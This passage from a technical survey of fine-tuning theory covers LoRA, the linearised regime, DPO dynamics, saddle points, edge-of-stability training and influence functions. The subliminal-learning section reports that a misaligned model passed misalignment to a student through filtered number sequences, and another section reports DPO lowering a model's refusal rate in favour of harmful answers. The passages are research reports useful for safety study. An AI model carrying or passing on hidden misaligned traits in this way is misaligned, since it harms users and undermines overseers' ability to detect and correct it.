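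The experiments used rank-8 LoRA on RoBERTa-base. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 cut the distance travelled from 0.96 to 0.35 and the difference in outputs from 1.47 to 1.12, with almost no loss of accuracy. The results on SST-2 were less tidy:

| $\lambda$ | Distance from start | Difference from linearised outputs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
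| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

A moderate penalty kept the weights much closer to their starting values but moved the outputs further from those of the linearised network. The most accurate model was among the least linear. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with the explicit penalty.

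They also propose predicting how well fine-tuning will go from the kernel's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. The condition number ranked four datasets correctly when they trained the same matrices on each. It looks like a weak guide to which layers to train on a given dataset. On IMDb film reviews, it varied by a factor of about 600 between choices of layers, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

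Ordinary training seldom includes this penalty. In full fine-tuning, AdamW's weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values. With LoRA, decay on the two thin matrices does pull the model back towards its starting point. The KL penalty in RLHF limits changes in the policy's probabilities, not in its weights.

Early stopping is another way to keep the weights close to their starting values. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove a theorem for transformers trained by gradient descent on squared error. The error of the linear approximation shrinks like one over the square root of the width. With $N$ examples and the best stopping time, the squared distance between the learned function and the true one shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. Unlike Malladi and colleagues,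 Sun and Raskutti don't assume that the pre-trained model nearly solves the task.

Their proof also relies on the stronger assumption that the pre-trained weights lie very close to the random weights where pre-training began, so pre-training must itself have been in the linear regime. But Simon and colleagues point out that linearised networks miss the feature learning seen in ordinary training, and that theories based on them often overstate how many examples a network needs. Most of what makes a pre-trained language model useful presumably comes from features it learned in pre-training.

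Sun and Raskutti tested a consequence of the theory on GPT-Neo-1.3B. If the kernel's $k$th eigenvalue shrinks like $k^{-2\beta}$, the error should shrink like $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, so tasks with a larger $\beta$ should need less data. The predicted order was correct for three regression tasks and for three classification tasks. But among the classification tasks, decay was fastest for Amazon reviews ($\beta=0.62$) and slowest for RTE ($\beta=0.51$), so ten times as much data should divide the error by 3.6 and 3.2 respectively. That difference is too small to explain why the model was near its best on Amazon reviews after fewer than 500 examples but improved slowly on RTE. None of these experiments measured whether training was linear.

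### Long reinforcement learning runs

None of these measurements covers reinforcement learning, and estimates from the learning rate are inconclusive. An Adam-like optimiser moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. In 2,300 steps at $10^{-6}$, a weight could move by 0.0023 if every step had the same sign, and by about 0.00005 if the signs were random. A typical weight in a layer with 4,096 inputs might have a size of 0.016, so the change is between about 0.3% and 15%. Even a 0.3% change doesn't establish linearity, because thousands of small, coordinated changes can alter the gradients a lot.

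The approximation tends to be less accurate for long responses, because errors in the log-probabilities of individual tokens can add up. If the linearised network's log-probability for each token is off by 0.01, always in the same direction, then its probability for a 10,000-token response is off by a factor of $e^{100}$. Independent errors of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a factor of about $e$.

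There is also less reason to expect linearity here than in Malladi and colleagues' tasks. Amazon's team chose prompts on which the model often failed, and both Amazon and Ai2 dropped the KL penalty in their reasoning runs. A developer could test the assumption by saving the gradients on a few hundred prompts at the start of training and comparing them with the gradients at later checkpoints. Until someone does this for a long run, a theorem that needs a fixed kernel gives little support to claims about long runs.

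### LoRA in the linearised regime

LoRA usually starts with one thin matrix random and the other zero. Its gradient is then a random projection of the full gradient, and random projections roughly preserve inner products. Malladi and colleagues use this to show that LoRA with a high enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent is in the linear regime, so is LoRA, and both learn nearly the same function.

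That result treats the output as linear in the two thin matrices. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) makes the weaker assumption that the output is linear in their product. The loss is then convex in the product but not in the two matrices, so bad local minima are possible.

For example, suppose that the weight change is a 2×2 matrix, that the target values are 1 and 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and that squared errors off the diagonal have three times the weight of those on it. With rank 1, training can settle on the matrix that has 1 in the top-left entry and 0 elsewhere, which gives a loss of 4. The matrix with 2 in the bottom-right entry and 0 elsewhere would give a loss of 1, but every small step towards it creates off-diagonal errors that add more to the loss than the better diagonal fit removes. A rank-2 matrix can fit all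 four entries.

Jang and colleagues prove that such traps disappear when the rank $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2}>KN$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $K$ here is the number of outputs per example. The theorem also needs a little weight decay and a tiny random perturbation of the loss. The proof uses a known fact about products of thin matrices: if gradient descent stops at a point that isn't a saddle and that doesn't use the full rank available, that point is a global minimum. A bad stopping point would therefore have to use all $r$ dimensions. This imposes $r(r+1)/2$ independent conditions, while the data provide only $KN$ adjustable quantities with which to satisfy them. When there are more conditions than quantities, the random perturbation rules out a coincidence.

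For 100,000 comparisons with one output each, the theorem requires a rank of at least 447, and rank 16 is enough for only 135. Supervised fine-tuning on millions of tokens, each with scores for a whole vocabulary, would need a higher rank than the weight matrices have. LoRA works well at much lower ranks, so the theorem's condition can't be the reason it works.

In *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails Loudly* (2025), Kim, Kim and Ryu replace the linear regime with the assumptions that a low-rank global minimum exists and that the loss curves upwards in a suitable sense along low-rank changes near it. Under these assumptions, training ends either at such a minimum or at a very different solution, with high rank and large weights, which a developer would notice. They argue that starting from zero and using weight decay make the second outcome unlikely.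 This guarantee is more useful in practice than one that needs a fixed kernel, but the curvature assumption is also hard to check in a large model.

### One step at a time

Some analyses need only a small learning rate, because they describe a single step from the current weights. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the effect of a step on example $x'$ as a product of three factors:

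$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x)\;\approx\;-\eta\,A(x)\,K(x,x')\,g(x')$$

The vector $g(x')$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores on the training example $x'$. The kernel $K$, computed at the current weights, maps this gradient to a change in the scores on $x$. The matrix $A(x)$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting their average under the policy.

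Ren and Sutherland use the formula to explain what happens when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely response. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and a step of gradient descent on their scores lowers the last one. The step raises the other three scores in proportion to their probabilities. With a learning rate of 1, the new probabilities are 68.3%, 25.3%, 6.2% and 0.2%. The second and third responses also lose probability, and only the most likely response gains. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

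DPO pushes down the rejected response in this way at every step. In their experiments with Pythia and Qwen models, preferred and rejected responses both became less likely during DPO, while the model grew more confident in whatever response it already favoured. They suggest first doing supervised fine-tuning on both responses, so that the rejected one isn't so unlikely when DPO starts.

### Why the preferred response can become less likely

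If every response to a prompt had its own adjustable score, a small DPO step would always make the preferred response more likely. The step would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected response's score by the same amount, and leave all other scores unchanged. A small step can therefore make the preferred response less likely only if responses share weights.

DPO can reduce its loss while making the preferred response less likely. Suppose a log-linear policy has a single weight. The preferred response has feature value 1, the rejected one has 0, and a third response that annotators never saw has 3. Their initial probabilities are 20%, 20% and 60%. DPO increases the weight because this makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, but it raises the relative probability of the third response even more. After an increase of 0.1, the probabilities are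 18.0%, 16.2% and 65.8%.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the general condition in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. For some positive $c$, a small DPO step changes them by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx\eta c\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx\eta c\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

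The difference between the two changes is $\eta c\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, so the margin always grows. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. In the example, the gradients are $-1$ and $-2$, so $g_w\cdot g_l = 2$ and $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. It is most likely when the two responses are similar, for instance when they share most of their words, and the rejected one has the longer gradient.

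The damage depends on which responses gain probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), DPO was meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably. In many training pairs, both responses were refusals. Training moved probability from refusals to harmful answers, and the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out pairs with very similar internal representations reduced the problem. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response also helps in theory, because it adds a positive multiple of $\|g_w\|^2$ to $\Delta\log\pi(y_w)$.

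### From one step to a full run

The error of the first-order formula in a single step is proportional to $\eta^2$. A run that covers a fixed training time $\tau$ takes $\tau/\eta$ steps, so the total error is proportional to $\eta\tau$, which is negligible if the learning rate is small enough. A small learning rate therefore justifies using the formula at every step with that step's own gradients, but not using the gradients from the start to predict the end.

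If the three responses in the one-weight example begin with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, the entanglement condition fails and the first step makes the preferred response more likely. Its probability peaks at 46.6% when the weight has increased by 0.27, then falls as the third response becomes more likely, reaching 7.5% when the weight has increased by 2. The prediction from the first step therefore gets the direction of the overall change wrong, even though the scores are exactly linear and their kernel never changes. This happens because the softmax's sensitivity to the scores changes with the probabilities.

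A conclusion about the whole run requires showing that the condition holds at every step, solving the dynamics, or measuring the relevant gradients at checkpoints. Ren and Sutherland combine these approaches. They assume that the pattern of influence between examples changes slowly, and they track the probabilities of many kinds of response throughout training to see whether the predicted trends appear.

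### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of these outputs, a fresh copy of the model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, a model became misaligned after fine-tuning on code with security flaws. A second model fine-tuned on numbers from the first also gave some misaligned answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

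They also prove a theorem about this, which assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss $L_T$, such as one that rewards liking owls. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any prompts. This step also lowers the student's $L_T$, unless it is exactly perpendicular to the teacher's step.

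The proof is a first-order calculation. Let $v$ be the teacher's step and let the rows of the matrix $J$ be the gradients of the outputs on the student's prompts. The teacher's outputs on those prompts differ from the student's by about $Jv$. With squared error, the student's step $u$ is a positive multiple of $J^\top Jv$, so $u\cdot v$ is a positive multiple of $\|Jv\|^2$ and can't be negative. Since $L_T$ falls fastest in the direction of $v$, a small step with $u\cdot v>0$ lowers $L_T$. The two models must start from the same weights, because the proof uses the same $J$ for both. Otherwise, the student's step mostly reflects how the two networks already differed and has no particular relation to $v$.

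In the linearised regime, the result extends from one step to a full run. Let the student train by gradient descent for any number of steps, with a learning rate of at most 1 divided by the greatest curvature of its loss, which is half the limit for stability. One can check that its total displacement $u$ then satisfies $\|u\|^2\le u\cdot v$. If the teacher's learning rate was $\alpha$ and the gradient of $L_T$ changes by at most $S$ times the change in the weights, it follows that

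$$L_T(\theta_0+u)\;\le\;L_T(\theta_0)-\Big(\frac1\alpha-\frac S2\Big)\,u\cdot v$$

So in the linearised regime, the student's $L_T$ never exceeds its starting value if $\alpha<2/S$, the usual stability condition for the teacher's gradient descent. This is not guaranteed outside that regime.

The owl experiment departs from the theorem's assumptions in other ways too. The teacher got its preference from an instruction rather than a gradient step, and the student learned from filtered text samples rather than the teacher's full output probabilities. The theorem therefore can't explain the result by itself, but its assumption about the starting point leads to a testable prediction.

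Cloud and colleagues tested it by pairing teachers and students from different models. Traits generally passed on only when both came from the same base model. Training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, for example, had no reliable effect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, and according to the paper these two models share an initialisation. Different language models also differ in architecture and training data, so the researchers ran a cleaner test on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to match extra teacher outputs that didn't stand for any digit. It could then recognise more than half of real digits if it had started from the teacher's initial weights. A student with the same architecture but different random initial weights didn't learn to recognise them.

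## Convergence to a local minimum

The subliminal-learning theorem follows the weights step by step. Many other results skip the path and start from the end point, on the assumption that the final weights are a local minimum of the loss. "Training has converged" can mean at least five things, though:

- The loss converges if it approaches a fixed value.
- The weights converge if they approach a fixed setting.
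- Training converges to a stationary point if the gradient is zero at the limiting weights. (Many theorems prove only that the gradient becomes small at some step.)
- It converges to a local minimum if no small change to the limiting weights would lower the loss.
- It converges to a global minimum if no change of any size would.

A developer normally sees only the loss curve, and a flat curve doesn't imply that the gradient is zero. Suppose the loss is $w^2/2$, training starts at $w=10$, and the learning rate starts at 0.1 and halves at every step. The weight converges to about 8.1, where the loss is still 33, because the steps shrink too fast for it to reach the minimum at $w=0$. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) warns that a rapidly vanishing learning rate can force convergence to arbitrary points in this way.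 Real schedules reduce the learning rate more slowly, but when a run ends with the learning rate falling towards zero, the loss curve flattens partly because of the schedule.

### Why gradients should shrink

The standard proof assumes a smooth loss $F$, whose gradient changes by at most $L$ times the change in the weights. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, quote the inequality that most analyses then use, called the descent lemma:

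$$F(\theta_{t+1})\;\le\;F(\theta_t)-\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2$$

If the learning rate is below $2/L$, the bracket is positive, and every step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. A loss with a lower limit $F_{\min}$ can fall only so far, so the gradients can't all stay large. With $\eta=1/L$, at least one of the first $T$ gradients satisfies

$$\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2L\,\big(F(\theta_0)-F_{\min}\big)}{T}$$

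If $L=100$ and the loss starts 2 above its lower limit, 10,000 steps are enough to reach a gradient of length 0.2 or less. The proof doesn't assume convexity, but the point with the small gradient may be a saddle or a maximum, and the proof doesn't bound the loss there.

Random batches weaken the result. Let $G^2$ be the average squared length of a batch gradient. The average squared length of the full gradient over the run is then at most

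$$\frac{F(\theta_0)-F_{\min}}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta LG^2}{2}$$

The second term doesn't shrink as training continues. Proofs that the gradient goes to zero therefore assume a shrinking learning rate, for example one proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. With a constant learning rate, like those in Amazon's and Ai2's reinforcement learning, the gradient may stay above some positive level even if the theorem's assumptions hold.

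### Avoiding saddle points

At a stationary point, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) describes how the loss curves in every direction. A strict saddle is a stationary point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so that the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. The conditions are:

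- The loss is twice continuously differentiable and smooth.
- Every step uses the full gradient, with a constant learning rate below $1/L$.
- The starting weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.

To conclude that training ends at a local minimum, one must also assume that the saddles are all strict and at most countable in number, and that the weights converge.

The one-number LoRA from the section on convexity, with loss $(ab-1)^2$, shows how the proof works. The point $(0,0)$ is a strict saddle, and each small step multiplies $a+b$ by $1+2\eta(1-ab)$. If training starts exactly on the line $a=-b$, the sum stays zero and the weights converge to the saddle. From any other start, the sum grows near the saddle and the weights move away from it. In general, the points that stay close to a strict saddle form a thin surface, like this line in the plane. Lee and colleagues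 trace the surface backwards through every possible number of steps. A step with $\eta<1/L$ is smooth and invertible, so the surface stays thin at each stage and a random start misses it.

The theorem doesn't bound how long the escape takes. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a start at $(1,-0.999999)$, $a+b$ takes about 140 steps to reach 1, and for most of that time the loss appears to have settled at 1.

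Later papers relaxed several conditions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) removed the requirement that saddles be countable, which matters because large networks have continuous families of equivalent weights. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extended the result to methods such as mirror descent and block coordinate descent. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) raised the limit on the learning rate from $1/L$ towards $2/L$ under an extra condition. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proved that stochastic gradient descent also avoids strict saddles with probability 1.

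Fine-tuning doesn't fit the condition on the starting point very well, because it starts from one particular checkpoint. One can partly repair this. Pre-training began at random weights, and a smooth, invertible step turns a distribution with a density into another with a density. So the checkpoint itself counts as a random start, provided that the steps of pre-training were small enough to be invertible. The repair doesn't work for LoRA, which starts with one matrix exactly at zero and therefore on a thin surface. (If both matrices started at zero, training would sit on the saddle and never move.)

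Deep networks also have saddles that aren't strict. With three layers of one weight each, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the loss $(abc-1)^2$, every second derivative is zero at the origin, so Lee and colleagues' theorem doesn't exclude convergence to it. But if the steps are very small, training leaves $a^2-b^2$ and $b^2-c^2$ almost unchanged, so the weights can't reach the origin unless both quantities start at or near zero. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves avoidance for a class of such saddles, but applying the result more widely to linear networks still depends on a conjecture.

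With noisy gradients and large steps, training can converge to a maximum. Suppose half of all batches multiply a weight by 0.2 and the other half multiply it by 2. One step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.4, so over many steps it goes to zero. But the average step moves the weight 10% further from zero, so zero is a local maximum of the average loss. *SGD can converge to local maxima* constructs examples like this, and others where stochastic gradient descent leaves a saddle arbitrarily slowly. These examples are artificial, but they show that the noise and step-size conditions in the positive theorems are necessary.

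None of these results guarantees that training reaches a global minimum, and for some networks it almost certainly doesn't. In *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Jentzen and Riekert (2024) study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and squared error. If no setting of the weights represents the target exactly, the probability of missing the global minimum approaches 1 as the network gets wider. This is because a "dead" unit, which outputs zero on every input, gets no gradient and so never changes, and a network with such a unit can't be at the global minimum. If each unit has a 1% chance of starting out dead, a network with 1,000 units has only a 0.004% chance of having no dead units. One dead unit in a thousand hardly matters, though, and Jentzen and Riekert stress that training may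 still find local minima that are almost as good.

### The edge of stability

All the proofs above about full gradients need a learning rate below $1/L$ or $2/L$. On a quadratic loss with curvature $a$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta a$. With $a=20$ and $\eta=0.09$, the factor is $-0.8$, so the weight overshoots the minimum but converges. With $\eta=0.11$, the factor is $-1.2$, and the weight diverges.

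Neural networks don't diverge like this. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with the full gradient and tracked the sharpness, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. The sharpness rose until it reached $2/\eta$, then hovered at or just above that value. The loss then rose on some steps but kept falling over longer periods. When they cut the learning rate $\eta$ from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately began rising again, towards the new limit of 300.

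Measuring the sharpness before training isn't enough to choose a learning rate that avoids this, because the sharpness can rise during training. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image network with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Based on the initial value, any learning rate up to 0.32 would be safe, but staying below the threshold for the whole run would require a rate below 0.0009. On a smaller network, a learning rate low enough to avoid the edge took 3,700 steps to make the same progress that a higher one made in 1,000.

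The loss $F(w)=w^2/(1+w^2)$ from the first section shows how training can be unstable without diverging. Its curvature at the minimum is 2, so gradient descent can't settle there with a learning rate above 1. With $\eta=1.44$, gradient descent from $w=1$ ends up alternating between 0.447 and $-0.447$. The loss is too steeply curved near the minimum for the weight to converge, but it flattens further out, which keeps the weight from diverging. The training loss stays constant because it is 0.167 at both points, even though the gradient has size 0.62 at every step. Lowering the learning rate to 0.5 brings the weight close to the minimum within a few steps.

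Ahn and colleagues proved in general that, for all but a negligible set of starting weights, gradient descent can't converge to a stationary point whose sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Their other examples suggest what happens instead. In one, they trained a network with two weights and the loss $(\theta_1\tanh\theta_2)^2$, starting near a minimum with sharpness 338, at a learning rate for which $2/\eta$ is 150. The weights oscillated across the valley of minima while drifting along it, and converged where the sharpness was about 150, at $\theta_1\approx8.7$. Without the tanh, which flattens the valley's sides, the weights diverged.

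Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, proved that training ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$ for an example function built to show the same behaviour. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses the mathematics of how a stable point gives way to a cycle as a parameter changes, which happens in the valley above when $\eta$ passes 1. Research has thus shifted from whether the descent lemma applies to why training works without it, though the rigorous results mostly concern small, special functions.

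It isn't clear how much of this carries over to fine-tuning. Cohen and colleagues found that with random batches the sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size still influence it strongly. They also found less sharpening in wide networks and on easy tasks. If fine-tuning barely changes the gradients, as in the linear regime of the previous section, the Hessian may barely change either. A low learning rate could then stay below the threshold throughout.

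### Gradients that don't vanish

In larger networks, the gradient can stay well above zero after the loss has levelled off. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet for 90 passes, dividing the learning rate by ten every 30 passes. At each learning rate, the loss levelled off but the length of the gradient stayed roughly the same. A run of 300 passes made no clear progress after about 50, and its gradient didn't shrink either. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way.

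Noise in a small sample makes the gradient look longer than it is. On ImageNet, the estimated length was 2.68 with a few hundred images and had levelled off at 0.70 by about 160,000, the sample size that Zhang and colleagues used. So noise accounts for most, but not all, of the apparent gradient in a small batch.

A non-zero gradient can be consistent with the theory, because the bound for random batches includes a term that doesn't shrink as training continues. That term is proportional to the learning rate, so a lower learning rate should give a smaller gradient. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite: lower learning rates came with larger gradients, more noise and higher sharpness. The proof treats $L$ and $G$ as fixed properties of the loss, but in these runs both rose as the learning rate fell, by enough to cancel the benefit.

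On CIFAR-10, the gradient did go to zero, because the network could fit nearly every example and, with cross-entropy, a tiny loss forces a tiny gradient. If the correct answer has probability $p$, the gradient with respect to the scores has length at most $1.42\,(1-p)$, which is at most 1.42 times the loss. When the training loss stays well above zero, nothing forces the gradient to be small.

Tran and colleagues found a similar split in the runs whose convexity they measured. The gradient shrank on CIFAR-10 and when they trained BERT with AdamW. It hardly shrank for GPT-2 and grew on ImageNet, although the loss kept falling in both cases. Their estimates of $L$ in the tuned runs were often between $10^3$ and $10^6$, which makes a bound proportional to $L$ nearly useless. The estimates rose whenever the schedule lowered the learning rate.

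Tran and colleagues also tested the descent argument more directly, by taking the inner product of each update with the gradient at the next step, which they call the update correlation. It is negative while training moves steadily downhill, because the next gradient still points against the last update. In nearly every network they trained, it was positive on average. The exception was GPT-2 on the Pile, but its correlation also became positive when they shuffled the data or switched to another dataset. In the valley with $\eta=1.44$, each update overshoots the minimum, and the product is 0.56 at every step. They suggest that real networks similarly bounce between the walls of a narrow ravine while progressing slowly along its floor.

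These results show that smoothness-based proofs can't explain why training succeeded, and that the gradient may never vanish, however long training continues.

All of these networks were trained from scratch, and most were small by today's standards. Comparable measurements for fine-tuning large language models are hard to find. A model that makes many passes over a few hundred examples probably resembles the CIFAR-10 runs, because it can fit every example. Amazon's supervised stage, which ended with its training loss well above zero, looks more like the ImageNet runs. Whether gradient descent would eventually converge is also partly moot, because developers released weights from before that point. Amazon's team deliberately used an early supervised checkpoint, and both Amazon and Ai2 ended reinforcement learning runs that were still improving.

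### Losses without a minimum

As the section on convexity mentioned, some losses have no minimum for training to reach. Write $m$ for the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, $\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$. If annotators always prefer the same response in a pair, the loss on that pair is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta m}\big)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is 0.313 at $m=10$ and 0.0067 at $m=50$, and it keeps falling as $m$ grows. The loss and the gradient both converge to zero while the weights grow without bound. If training could adjust $m$ directly in very small steps, it would take 56 times as long to reach $m=50$ as to reach $m=10$. In practice, the number of steps and the learning rate therefore determine where $m$ ends up.

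The KL penalty fails to prevent this because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 100% implies an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs the penalty for any positive $\beta$. At $m=50$, the odds between the two responses have already changed by a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the labels for each pair are automatically unanimous. Even if 10% of annotators would have chosen the other response, a network that can fit each pair separately is trained as if everyone agreed. If the labels for a pair reflect the disagreement, so that 10% of them are reversed, the best $m$ is finite and satisfies $\sigma(\beta m)=0.9$, which gives $m\approx 22$ for $\beta=0.1$.

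Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed a remedy called identity preference optimisation (IPO). Their objective rewards a response for the probability that people prefer it, instead of the reward that Bradley-Terry infers from that probability. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has something finite to balance. With a penalty coefficient $\tau$, the loss on a labelled pair becomes

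$$\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

This is a parabola with its minimum at $m=1/(2\tau)$. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, and if 10% of labels are reversed the optimum is 4. The two methods differ most when annotators agree:

| Labels that favour the same response | Best $m$ under DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | Best $m$ under IPO, $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
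| 100% | None (grows forever) | 5 |

IPO ensures that a log-linear policy has a best setting of the weights, but gradient descent may not find the best setting for a deep network. Like DPO, IPO can make the preferred response less likely. It also pushes every pair that was labelled only once towards the same gap, whether one response is slightly better or far better.

Like the DPO loss, the supervised fine-tuning loss has no minimum at finite scores when each prompt has one demonstration. It falls towards zero as the demonstration's probability approaches 1, which a softmax with finite scores never reaches. In reinforcement learning, a tabular policy has a finite optimum only because of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, as in Amazon's and Ai2's reasoning runs, the expected reward keeps rising towards its limit as the scores of the best responses grow.

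Weight decay often restores a minimum by penalising large weights, but it can also remove one. Many networks have normalisation layers, which divide their input by its size, so doubling the weights just before such a layer may leave the output unchanged. Ahn and colleagues point out that a loss with weight decay then has no stationary point unless those weights are zero. The gradient of the data loss is perpendicular to the weights, while weight decay pulls them straight towards zero, so the two can't cancel. Shrinking the weights always lowers the total loss, but at zero the division is undefined. Developers usually add a small constant to the divisor, and stationary points then exist only where the layer's input is about as small as that constant and the loss is extremely sharp. AdamW applies weight decay by default, so a fine-tuning run may have no stationary point it could plausibly reach.

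### Small gradients far from the optimum

A small gradient also doesn't mean that training is finished, as the plateau in the RLHF objective showed. Suppose a correct answer has probability $p=0.001$ and earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the correct answer's score is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001. Supervised training on a demonstration of the correct answer gives a gradient of size $1-p=0.999$ on the same score. The reward gradient is just as small when the model is right 99.9% of the time, so its size alone doesn't show whether the model has learned the answer.

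If training changes only this score, in very small steps, raising $p$ from 0.001 to one half takes about 128 times as long with the reward as with the demonstration. That calculation uses the exact gradient. When $p$ is 0.001, a batch of 16 sampled responses, the number used in Amazon's reasoning stage, has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one.

In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved the general result that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the reward has a small standard deviation under the model's own responses, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. In the example above, the gradient on the correct answer's score equals the variance of the reward. In experiments on a set of language tasks and in controlled settings, they found that such prompts were common and that reinforcement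 learning made extremely slow progress on them. The most promising remedy was the usual practice of supervised fine-tuning first. A few steps on as little as 1% of the prompts could be enough, since this initial training only needs to make good responses common enough for the model to find some by itself.

It therefore makes sense that Amazon keeps only prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds, but this doesn't help with the prompts it leaves out.

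The same arithmetic applies to rare bad behaviour. If a harmful response has probability 0.001 and reduces the reward by 1 unit, the gradient that lowers its score is also about 0.001. Reinforcement learning can therefore come close to a stationary point while the model still behaves this way, and a developer who deploys the model to millions of users will see the harmful response thousands of times.

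### Influence functions

Some methods for studying a trained model assume that its weights are at a local minimum of the loss. Influence functions, for example, estimate how the weights would have differed without one training example, which helps researchers trace a behaviour back to the data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

The derivation is short. At a minimum $\theta^*$ of the average loss over $n$ examples, the gradient is zero. Removing an example $z$ takes away its share of the gradient, $\nabla\ell(z)/n$, so the remaining gradient at $\theta^*$ is $-\nabla\ell(z)/n$. If $H$ is the Hessian, moving the weights by $\Delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\Delta$. The gradient is zero again when

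$$\Delta=\frac1n\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

The formula requires a zero gradient at the starting point and an invertible Hessian. It also assumes that retraining would end at the nearby minimum rather than a distant one.

Suppose we fit a single weight $w$ to 100 numbers using the squared error $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$. The numbers have a mean of 3, and one of them is 13. At the minimum, $w=3$, the formula predicts that removing the 13 lowers $w$ by 0.1, and the true change is 0.101. Now suppose training starts at $w=0$ and stops halfway, at 1.5. Retraining without the 13 for the same number of steps would lower the result by about 0.05, but the formula gives 0.115.

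In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced such errors by splitting the difference between the formula and actual retraining into five parts. One comes from stopping before convergence. Others come from starting the retraining at the current weights and from penalising movement away from them, a penalty researchers add to make the Hessian invertible. They concluded that influence functions in neural networks are often a poor guide to retraining but a good approximation to what they called the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the weights would change if one raised the loss on the example while keeping the model's other outputs, and its weights, close to their current values.

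In the example with the stopped run, the response function treats the current output of 1.5 as the target for all 100 numbers and then pushes the output slightly away from the 13. The weight falls by 0.116, almost exactly what the formula gave. The two agree because the current weights are always a minimum of the new objective, whether or not they are a minimum of the training loss. A researcher can still use the result to find influential or mislabelled examples, but not to claim that a model trained without an example would have lacked the behaviour.

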